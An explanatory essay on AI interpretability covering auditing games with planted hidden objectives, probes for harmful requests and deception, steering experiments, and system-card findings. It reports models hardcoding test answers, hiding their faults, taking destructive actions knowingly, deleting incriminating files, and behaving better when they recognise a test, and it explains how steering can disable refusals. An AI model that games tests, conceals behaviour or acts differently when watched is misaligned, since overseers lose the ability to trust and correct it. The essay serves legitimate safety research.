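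Somani concludes that at this scale "we must build the object we can verify". The seL4 team also designed its kernel to make proof easier, but the seL4 theorem is about the kernel that people use, while Somani's is about a modified model. Before the programs replaced them, removing both of the original heads still left 1,256 of the 1,280 answers correct. The model evidently had another way to close quotations, which the certified circuit doesn't explain.

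### The case for small domains

Somani does not regard the short list of prompts as a defect, and argues that researchers should build up a collection of explanations that are each exact on a limited domain. On this view, a guarantee about everything a language model might do is the wrong goal, because nobody has a formal definition of harmful output and no foreseeable method could cover every possible prompt. Researchers who insist on such a guarantee will, on the same view, either prove something empty or become overconfident. Engineers can prove that one routine in a web browser never writes outside its own memory, even though nobody can prove that the whole browser will never crash. For a language model, a comparable result might be a proof that a certain circuit cannot switch on a forbidden feature for any input in the domain.

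Requiring an explanation to be exact has a clear advantage, because a single counterexample then refutes it. In another of Somani's experiments, a short program matched a quotation circuit on every example in the dataset. A solver, a program that searches for inputs that break a claim, then found a sequence of three symbols for which the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one. This mismatch would not have refuted an explanation that only had to be roughly right.

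The history of software verification supports part of this case. Microsoft and Intel benefited from proving narrow properties, and neither tried to prove that a whole product was correct. But their proofs still covered a very wide range of inputs. The seL4 theorem likewise covers any request that a hostile program might send. A list of 1,280 prompts leaves out almost everything an attacker would try. For a list that short, as Somani acknowledges, running the circuit on every prompt is enough to show which quotation mark it chooses.

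A limited domain is more useful if people can tell when an input falls outside it. Maurer pointed out in 1979 that a program can test whether its input meets the conditions of a proof. Developers could similarly compare a model's activations with the certified ranges in Ladner and Althoff's boxes as the model runs, and raise an alarm when an activation falls outside them. At present each box surrounds a few versions of one sentence, so the alarm would go off for almost everything people type.

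## Looking inside models to find hidden faults

Most interpretability researchers look inside a model for signs of a fault rather than trying to prove anything about it. The evidence they get is much like a test result, and its strength depends on how often the method finds faults that are really there. Nobody has a complete list of the faults in any language model, so to measure this, researchers plant a fault and see who can find it.

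### Anthropic's auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind, which it called an auditing game. One group trained a language model to pursue an objective and keep it secret. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

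Four results are too few to show which tools mattered, and a team that knows the answer can't play again. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described giving the same game to an AI agent, which researchers could run repeatedly. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent then confirmed that it did.

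A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, partly because it tended to stick to an early guess. When the researchers' system pooled findings from many agents working in parallel, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic found that interpretability and searching the training data were both key to winning. This is good evidence that looking inside a model can help, but it comes from one planted fault, and Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agent.

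### Fourteen faults and 56 models

Sheshadri and colleagues tried the same approach with 14 faults. Some of their models flatter users, some invent citations, and some lean slightly towards Russia's interests when they discuss policy. The researchers planted each fault by training some models on conversations that display it and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator could chat with the model and, in most set-ups, use one extra tool. It then listed ten guesses about the fault and succeeded if any of them was right.

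| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Choose the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Steer the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't require access to the model's internals. They worked well only when a second AI system wrote many varied prompts, and otherwise did no better than ordinary chat.

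One of the faults was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the investigator had models with this fault write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the investigator identified the fault in 29 of 32 runs on the models with the weaker training against confession. None of the internal tools helped with this fault.

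Internal tools did help find some other faults. In one set of runs on a model biased against AI regulation, the investigator found the fault in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The investigator found it 15 times with each of two of the prompting tools.

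On average, internal tools worked better than chatting with the model only when the model had learned its fault from documents and had received the weaker training against confessing it. For models with the stronger training, the tools made the investigator slightly less successful. This is discouraging because the main reason to look inside a model is that it may conceal its faults.

Sometimes the investigator got the right evidence from the tool but didn't follow it up. For example, some models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into their code. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

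These results also show how much the value of a clean audit can vary. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden fault, and that audits never raise false alarms. If an audit finds 87% of the faults, about the rate for the best tool on the easiest models, 13 of the 913 models that pass are faulty, or 1.4%. If it finds 22%, the average on the hardest models, 78 of the 978 that pass are faulty, or 8%. An auditor who doesn't know how a fault arose can't tell which figure applies.

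### When a model explains itself

An investigator with a tool for examining a model's internals may succeed only because the model would have explained its behaviour to anyone who asked. To separate the tool's contribution from the model's own explanations, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depends on only one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give the true reason for each decision, a third learned to give a false one, and the rest were not trained to explain themselves. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, usually with the output of one tool, and then had to predict others.

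| What the investigator had besides the ten decisions | True reasons | No training in explaining | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The reasons the model gave | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Asking the model for its reasons worked best when those reasons were true, and slightly misled the investigator when they were false. Relevance patching, which estimates how strongly each fact in the input pushes the decision towards yes or no, helped in every case. The sparse autoencoder gave almost no sign of whether a fact affected the decision, which is what an auditor needs to know. Some other internal tools mostly showed which fact the model was reading about, such as the car's colour, whether or not that fact affected the decision.

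The test was easier than a real audit because the investigator knew there was a rule and had a list of every fact it could use. A coding agent then spent about 25 hours trying 78 variations on the investigator and improved on relevance patching by only one or two percentage points.

### Faults that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behaviour that had arisen on its own. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B was explaining a function with the header randomNum(max, min). It wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns numbers from 2 to 11. The model made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names probably caused the mistake.

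Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked AI investigators to predict how changing a prompt would affect a behaviour. Some investigators saw only the conversation. Others could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. None of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models tested. This was true of investigators from three companies, and it remained true after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the investigator used each tool.

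The tools' output usually included the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. Among the changes that affected the behaviour, the output of the tool that describes activations included the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The study excluded tools that alter activations, because an investigator could have used them to nearly run the experiment it was supposed to predict.

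Planted faults may therefore make internal tools look better than they are, because training a model on one narrow behaviour can leave obvious traces in its activations. But a tool's poor result may also partly reflect a badly made test model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting a fault often damages the rest of the model. They retrained 80 of the *Pando* models by a gentler method and repeated the tests with nine tools. One of these was the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they would produce at the end. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

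### Detecting harmful requests with a simple probe

People can also detect something inside a model without understanding how the model represents it. A linear probe is a simple detector that researchers train on labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold. With activations of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, 1 and 1, the total is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, so a probe with a threshold of 2 outputs "yes". A real probe may have thousands of weights, and researchers can use it without interpreting them.

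In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared how well linear probes and sparse autoencoders detect harmful requests to the model Gemma 2 9B. They trained the detectors on 4,046 examples, including some harmful requests disguised by jailbreaks and some alarming text paired with a harmless instruction, such as to count its words. They then tested the detectors on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that had not appeared in training.

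The team measured each detector by the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

Detectors using a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data, and those using about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had expected the autoencoder to do better on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations had lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstruction, its score on unfamiliar requests fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

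The autoencoder did help to clean the data. One of its features responded to question marks, which led the team to notice that only the harmless examples contained questions. Without the correction, the probe might have learned to look for question marks too. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could also expose such problems. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* reports that promising results for autoencoders disappeared whenever the researchers tried hard to find a strong simple method for comparison.

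Smith and colleagues decided to give lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders. They still thought the technique useful for exploring unexplained behaviour, but no longer expected it to transform the field, and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They turned to work such as comparing models before and after training and studying models deliberately trained to deceive. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) later reported the same result on two newer models, in a test of predicting decisions about using software tools. Probes on the raw activations outperformed the autoencoder's features on every measure, although the researchers kept those features in their monitor because people can inspect them.

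### What a good score leaves unknown

A probe's score applies only to faults like those in its test set. Suppose a probe for deception catches all 300 deceptive answers in a test. If future deceptive answers come from the same source, its miss rate is probably below 1%, because a probe that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time.

Now suppose that one deceptive answer in ten is of a kind that nobody thought to include, and that the probe misses all of these. The overall miss rate could then be

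0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

If half of the deceptive answers are of the new kind, it could be just over 50%. The test result is 300 out of 300 in every case, so a larger test of the same kind would not help.

Smith and colleagues partly dealt with this by testing on unfamiliar jailbreaks, but these were still disguises people already knew about. An attacker can keep trying new ones until one gets past the probe. Testing is harder for deception because people can usually tell whether a request is harmful by reading it, but can't always tell whether a model is deceiving them. As with ordinary software testing, success on known cases is useful evidence but does not rule out a rare fault.

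### Internal evidence in system cards

AI companies usually release a major model with a system card, a report on its abilities and risks. Anthropic's cards include evidence from inside the model, often to interpret behaviour that testers have already seen. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive while it engages in them", which makes the fault more worrying than a misjudgement would be. Anthropic still released the model, whose behaviour it judged better aligned than that of other developers' models.

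Anthropic also looks for internal signs that a model has recognised a test, because this may change how it behaves. Suppressing these signs in Claude Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The same technique increased deceptive behaviour more in a later model than in earlier ones. AllThings.How reports that Anthropic said this needed further work and had not fully resolved it before release.

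In these cases, evidence from inside a model changed what Anthropic told people about it but did not stop its release. Events outside the laboratory may matter more. In September 2026, with Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of alignment risk from very low to low, citing disclosed incidents.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier card, argues that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than its methods justify. Many of the evaluators were AI models from the same family as the one under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique also points out that monitoring a model's written reasoning misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

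That second problem is getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) introduced a report on how oversight might weaken, based partly on interviews with 25 experts. In December, the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. This strengthens the case for looking inside models, but the institute concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

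### One defence among several, or the main hope

Neel Nanda, a founding figure in mechanistic interpretability and one of the researchers behind Google DeepMind's comparison, expects no current line of research to produce highly reliable ways of checking superintelligent systems. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) applies this view to both questioning and interpretability. A sufficiently intelligent system could get round tests of its behaviour. Interpretability methods make errors, researchers have no correct answers to check their results against, and deception is hard to rule out. Nanda therefore recommends combining several imperfect defences, including interpretability.

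How much each layer adds depends on whether the layers fail on the same models. Suppose questioning and an internal method each miss 20% of deceptive models. If their misses are unrelated, 4% of deceptive models get past both, but if they miss the same models, 20% do. A mediocre internal method could therefore be valuable if it catches what questioning misses, and average success rates like those in *AuditBench* don't show whether it does.

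Some readers thought that Nanda was still too hopeful. In a reply to *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, one doubted that internal evidence would convince others that a model was deceptive. A company would probably want to see bad behaviour before it gave up a valuable model. The reader also noted that interpretability does not obviously help people safely use a model they already know is deceptive.

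The case for a more ambitious kind of understanding starts from the fact that any portfolio of detectors can only test for faults people have thought of. Amodei points out that people can currently find jailbreaks only by trial and error. If they could look inside a model, they might be able to work out what dangerous knowledge it has. They might also be able to set firm limits on its behaviour, and Amodei thinks the lack of such limits keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses. A portfolio of detectors would provide neither benefit, however well it scored on known faults.

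The results so far favour Nanda's position over Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. But they come from current tools, and better ones might succeed. Nanda has become more pessimistic about that too, and said in an interview with Wiblin that the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead.

If a network contains a definite set of concepts, a sufficiently good tool could list them all, and the absence of deception from the list would be some evidence that the network isn't deceptive. After years of work on sparse autoencoders, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether such a set exists.

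## Changing a model's behaviour through its internals

Even if interpretability tools are unreliable at finding faults, they might still help people correct them. In ordinary software, a programmer who understands a bug generally knows which line to fix. Researchers have tested whether the same is true of language models, by changing a model's activations or weights and observing how its output changes.

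### Steering with a direction

A common way to steer a model has four steps:

1. Researchers collect some texts that involve a concept, such as baseball, and some that don't.
2. They record the model's activations at one layer, average them for each group, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is called a direction.
3. While the model answers a new request, they add a multiple of the direction to its activations at that layer, or subtract it to suppress the concept. The later layers then carry on as usual.
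4. They read the output and try other multiples.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, which average (4, 1, 3) for texts about baseball and (2, 1, 2) for other texts. The direction is the difference, (2, 0, 1). If a request for a poem produces (1, 1, 2), adding the direction once gives (3, 1, 3) and subtracting it gives (−1, 1, 1). Adding it may make the model write a poem about baseball.

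The same invented layer shows how steering can have side effects. Suppose the later layers refuse a request whenever the second activation exceeds the first by more than 1. The model refuses a dangerous request that produces (1, 3, 2). Adding the baseball direction changes the activations to (3, 3, 3), and the model complies. Subtracting the direction from the activations for the harmless poem request gives (−1, 1, 1), and the model refuses to write the poem. The baseball direction has nothing to do with danger, but it changes the first activation, which the refusal rule uses.

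### Where a fact is stored and where to change it

Researchers can also edit a model's weights, which makes a lasting change. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used a method called causal tracing to test whether finding where a model stores a fact helps researchers change it.

Given the words "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model assigned a 92% probability to "Seattle". When researchers added random noise to the numbers representing "The Space Needle" (its activations), the probability fell to 0.1%. They then copied the original activations back in, a few layers at a time. The layers where this made "Seattle" likely again are the ones that carry the information about the Space Needle's location.

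An earlier group had used the average results of such tracing to choose which layer to edit. Their method, ROME, rewrites weights in one layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and edited each fact at several layers. If location mattered, edits should have worked best where the tracing results were strongest. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

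ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for location to explain. But the researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. Location could have explained much of the rest, but the tracing results never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

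Hase and colleagues suggest that a model builds up information over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Their experiments covered simple facts in two models that are now old and small. Tracing also gives only limited understanding, because it shows where information is but not how the model uses it. It did help editors somewhat by drawing attention to the end of the subject's name, where edits work better on average. Even so, people could change the model's output very reliably, and tracing where it stored each fact hardly helped them do so.

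### Steering compared with asking

Most people who want a model to write about a concept such as baseball ask for it in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting and with fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. It tested 500 concepts on two sizes of the model Gemma 2. For each concept, the model answered ten ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The researchers combined the scores using the harmonic mean, which a low score on any of the three pulls down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0.

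They also measured how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text, from 0.5 (guessing) to 1 (perfect).

| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| A direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
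| Sparse autoencoder feature, chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but among the worst for steering. Choosing autoencoder features that detected their concepts better did not improve steering. Success at detecting something in a model is therefore poor evidence that people will be able to change it.

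Stronger steering also made the model worse at following instructions, whichever steering method the researchers used.

Part of the autoencoders' poor result came from bad labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by matching them to the tags that users had put on posts in 11 online forums. A feature that was active in posts tagged "baseball" but rarely in others got that label. They kept only the best matches, and for several forums these features steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*. A better account of what a feature represents therefore gave more control, though still less than prompting. The result applies to selected features, not typical ones. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in products than in research.

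They also point out that the comparison with prompting may be unfair, because developers train models to follow prompts. But anyone choosing a method of control will want the one that works best, whatever the reason.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

Asking is less useful when researchers want to know how a model would behave if it didn't think it was being tested, because the model may not believe them when they say the situation is real. Anthropic instead suppresses the internal signs that the model has recognised a test, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6.

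In Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, researchers chose ten autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and made four more directions from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted one direction at a time while the model worked through situations meant to elicit wrongdoing, such as deleting evidence against itself.

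| Test | Sonnet 4.5, unaltered | Sonnet 4.5, one direction suppressed | The older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting situations | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 0% | At most a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 0% | 0% | Not reported |

The percentages are rates of misaligned actions. In the first test, the unaltered model said more than 80% of the time that it was probably being tested, and suppressing any of the 14 directions made it say so less often. Ten random features of the same strength as the chosen ones produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the chosen directions did more than disrupt the model in general ways.

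The effect of these directions is less certain. Anthropic could not rule out that some of them also carried information about ethics, in which case subtracting them would have weakened the model's scruples directly. In one example, the altered model deleted incriminating files without visibly reasoning about it, and the researchers thought its reasoning might have got worse. When nobody interfered with the model, four of the features only weakly predicted misbehaviour in 1,000 answers from an earlier version. A direction may therefore have much less influence in ordinary use than when researchers steer the model with it.

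In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing three directions connected with being tested or watched moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model, but hardly changed deception. The researchers kept the steering weak because much stronger steering produced strange outputs.

Later system cards report more on whether models recognise tests than on how this recognition affects their behaviour. The analysis of internals in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes reading the model's activations but not suppressing anything. Some of its examples suggest that recognising a test could improve or worsen a model's behaviour. In one pattern, the activations indicated that the model took a situation for a fake test of whether it would refuse, and it complied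 anyway. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's investigators linked recognition of a test to a choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts. The LessWrong writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no indication of how this changed the model's behaviour.

A simpler experiment gave a partial answer without intervening on the model's internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line to a prompt, saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single task, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is larger than any change in the table for Sonnet 4.5.

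Anthropic's steering experiments come closest to showing a use for steering that prompting can't easily replace, which is helping people predict how a model may behave outside a test. The prediction is rough because the size of the effect depended on which direction the researchers suppressed and which situations they tried.

### Steering during training

Researchers have also used directions to stop a model from learning a trait. *Persona vectors* are directions for traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training methods, explains that adding such a direction during fine-tuning can prevent the trait.

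A simple example shows why this might work. Suppose a model starts at a level of 2 along the sycophancy direction, and fitting the training examples requires a level of 5. Ordinary training changes the weights until the model reaches 5 on its own. If researchers add 3 during training, the total is already 5, so the examples no longer push the weights in that direction. When training ends, the researchers stop adding 3 and the model is back at 2.

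In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tried this on three models, using training data full of either sycophancy or hallucination (invented facts). Without steering, fine-tuning raised the models' scores for the trait from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the effect of the strongest steering and the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard test.

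| Trait | Model | Trait score with steering | Success of harmful requests, without and with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 8% → 12% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2.5 7B | 60% | 20% → 14% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2.5 14B | 76% | 48% → 48% |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 61% → 22% |
| Hallucination | Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 72% → 4% |
| Hallucination | Qwen 2.5 14B | 70% | 91% → 6% |

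The hallucination direction did more to restore refusals than to prevent hallucination. In this case the side effect was welcome. It may have occurred because the training data had damaged the models' refusals and steering undid some of the damage. But the models' scores for general knowledge and coherence hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the side effect.

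Running more safety tests may not settle whether a change made a model safer, because the results can conflict. When Tang and colleagues steered the larger Qwen model against sycophancy, its compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% in one test, while its score for harmful answers fell from 67% to 61% in another. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

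A direction's name can also be a poor guide to its effects. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, turning up directions for feeling peaceful or relaxed made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions. Turning up directions for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect.

Choosing a steering direction that doesn't overlap with the one for refusal may not prevent side effects. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) cites work showing that behaviours can still interfere with each other after the overlap is removed, and that the similarity of two directions poorly predicts what steering will do. This is plausible because the later layers don't simply add up their inputs. The paper also cites evidence that a direction that works on some prompts may be unreliable on others.

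### Changing a model without understanding it

Training is much more powerful than steering, and it requires little knowledge of the model's internals. Tang and colleagues raised unwanted traits to nearly 100% by fine-tuning on examples alone. The rate of misaligned actions in the sabotage test fell from over 40% in Claude Sonnet 4 to zero in Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests reversed only a small part of that improvement.

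But developers who train a model without understanding it may not know what else they have changed. The data that taught models to hallucinate also weakened their refusals. Training made Sonnet 4.5 behave better in tests, but it also strengthened the internal signs that the model recognised a test, so its good scores were harder to interpret. Researchers used interpretability to check the improvement, through the suppression experiments. When they suppressed the same kinds of directions in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, it misbehaved considerably more, and in some cases more than Sonnet 4. The final version never misbehaved more than Sonnet 4 under suppression, which suggests that further training had improved its behaviour and had not merely taught it to spot tests.

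Companies can also control a model from outside. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that in a narrow set of cases it would steer the model away from helping to develop advanced AI models, without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, a commentary on the release, reports that the company dropped the hidden steering within 48 hours after strong objections. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go visibly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The secrecy was probably a bigger problem than the steering, but the replacement does not require knowing what any direction inside the model means.

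### What steering can guarantee

None of these experiments rules any behaviour out, because they measure only how often something happened on the prompts that researchers tried.

Steering can provide one guarantee that covers every prompt, but only about the activations. In the layer with three activations, the amount of "baseball" is twice the first number plus the third, so for (1, 1, 2) it is 4. Subtracting 0.8 times the direction (2, 0, 1) gives (−0.6, 1, 1.2), which reduces the amount to 0. A few lines of code can subtract the right multiple for any activations, and simple algebra proves that the resulting amount is always 0, apart from rounding errors.

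The proof does not show that the model will never mention baseball. The model might represent baseball in another way, or a later layer might work it out again from what remains. Hase and colleagues found that an edit in one layer could override information in others, and Hadad and colleagues described a small network with two separate circuits for the same answer. To extend the guarantee from activations to behaviour, somebody would have to prove that no prompt could lead the model to mention baseball by another route.
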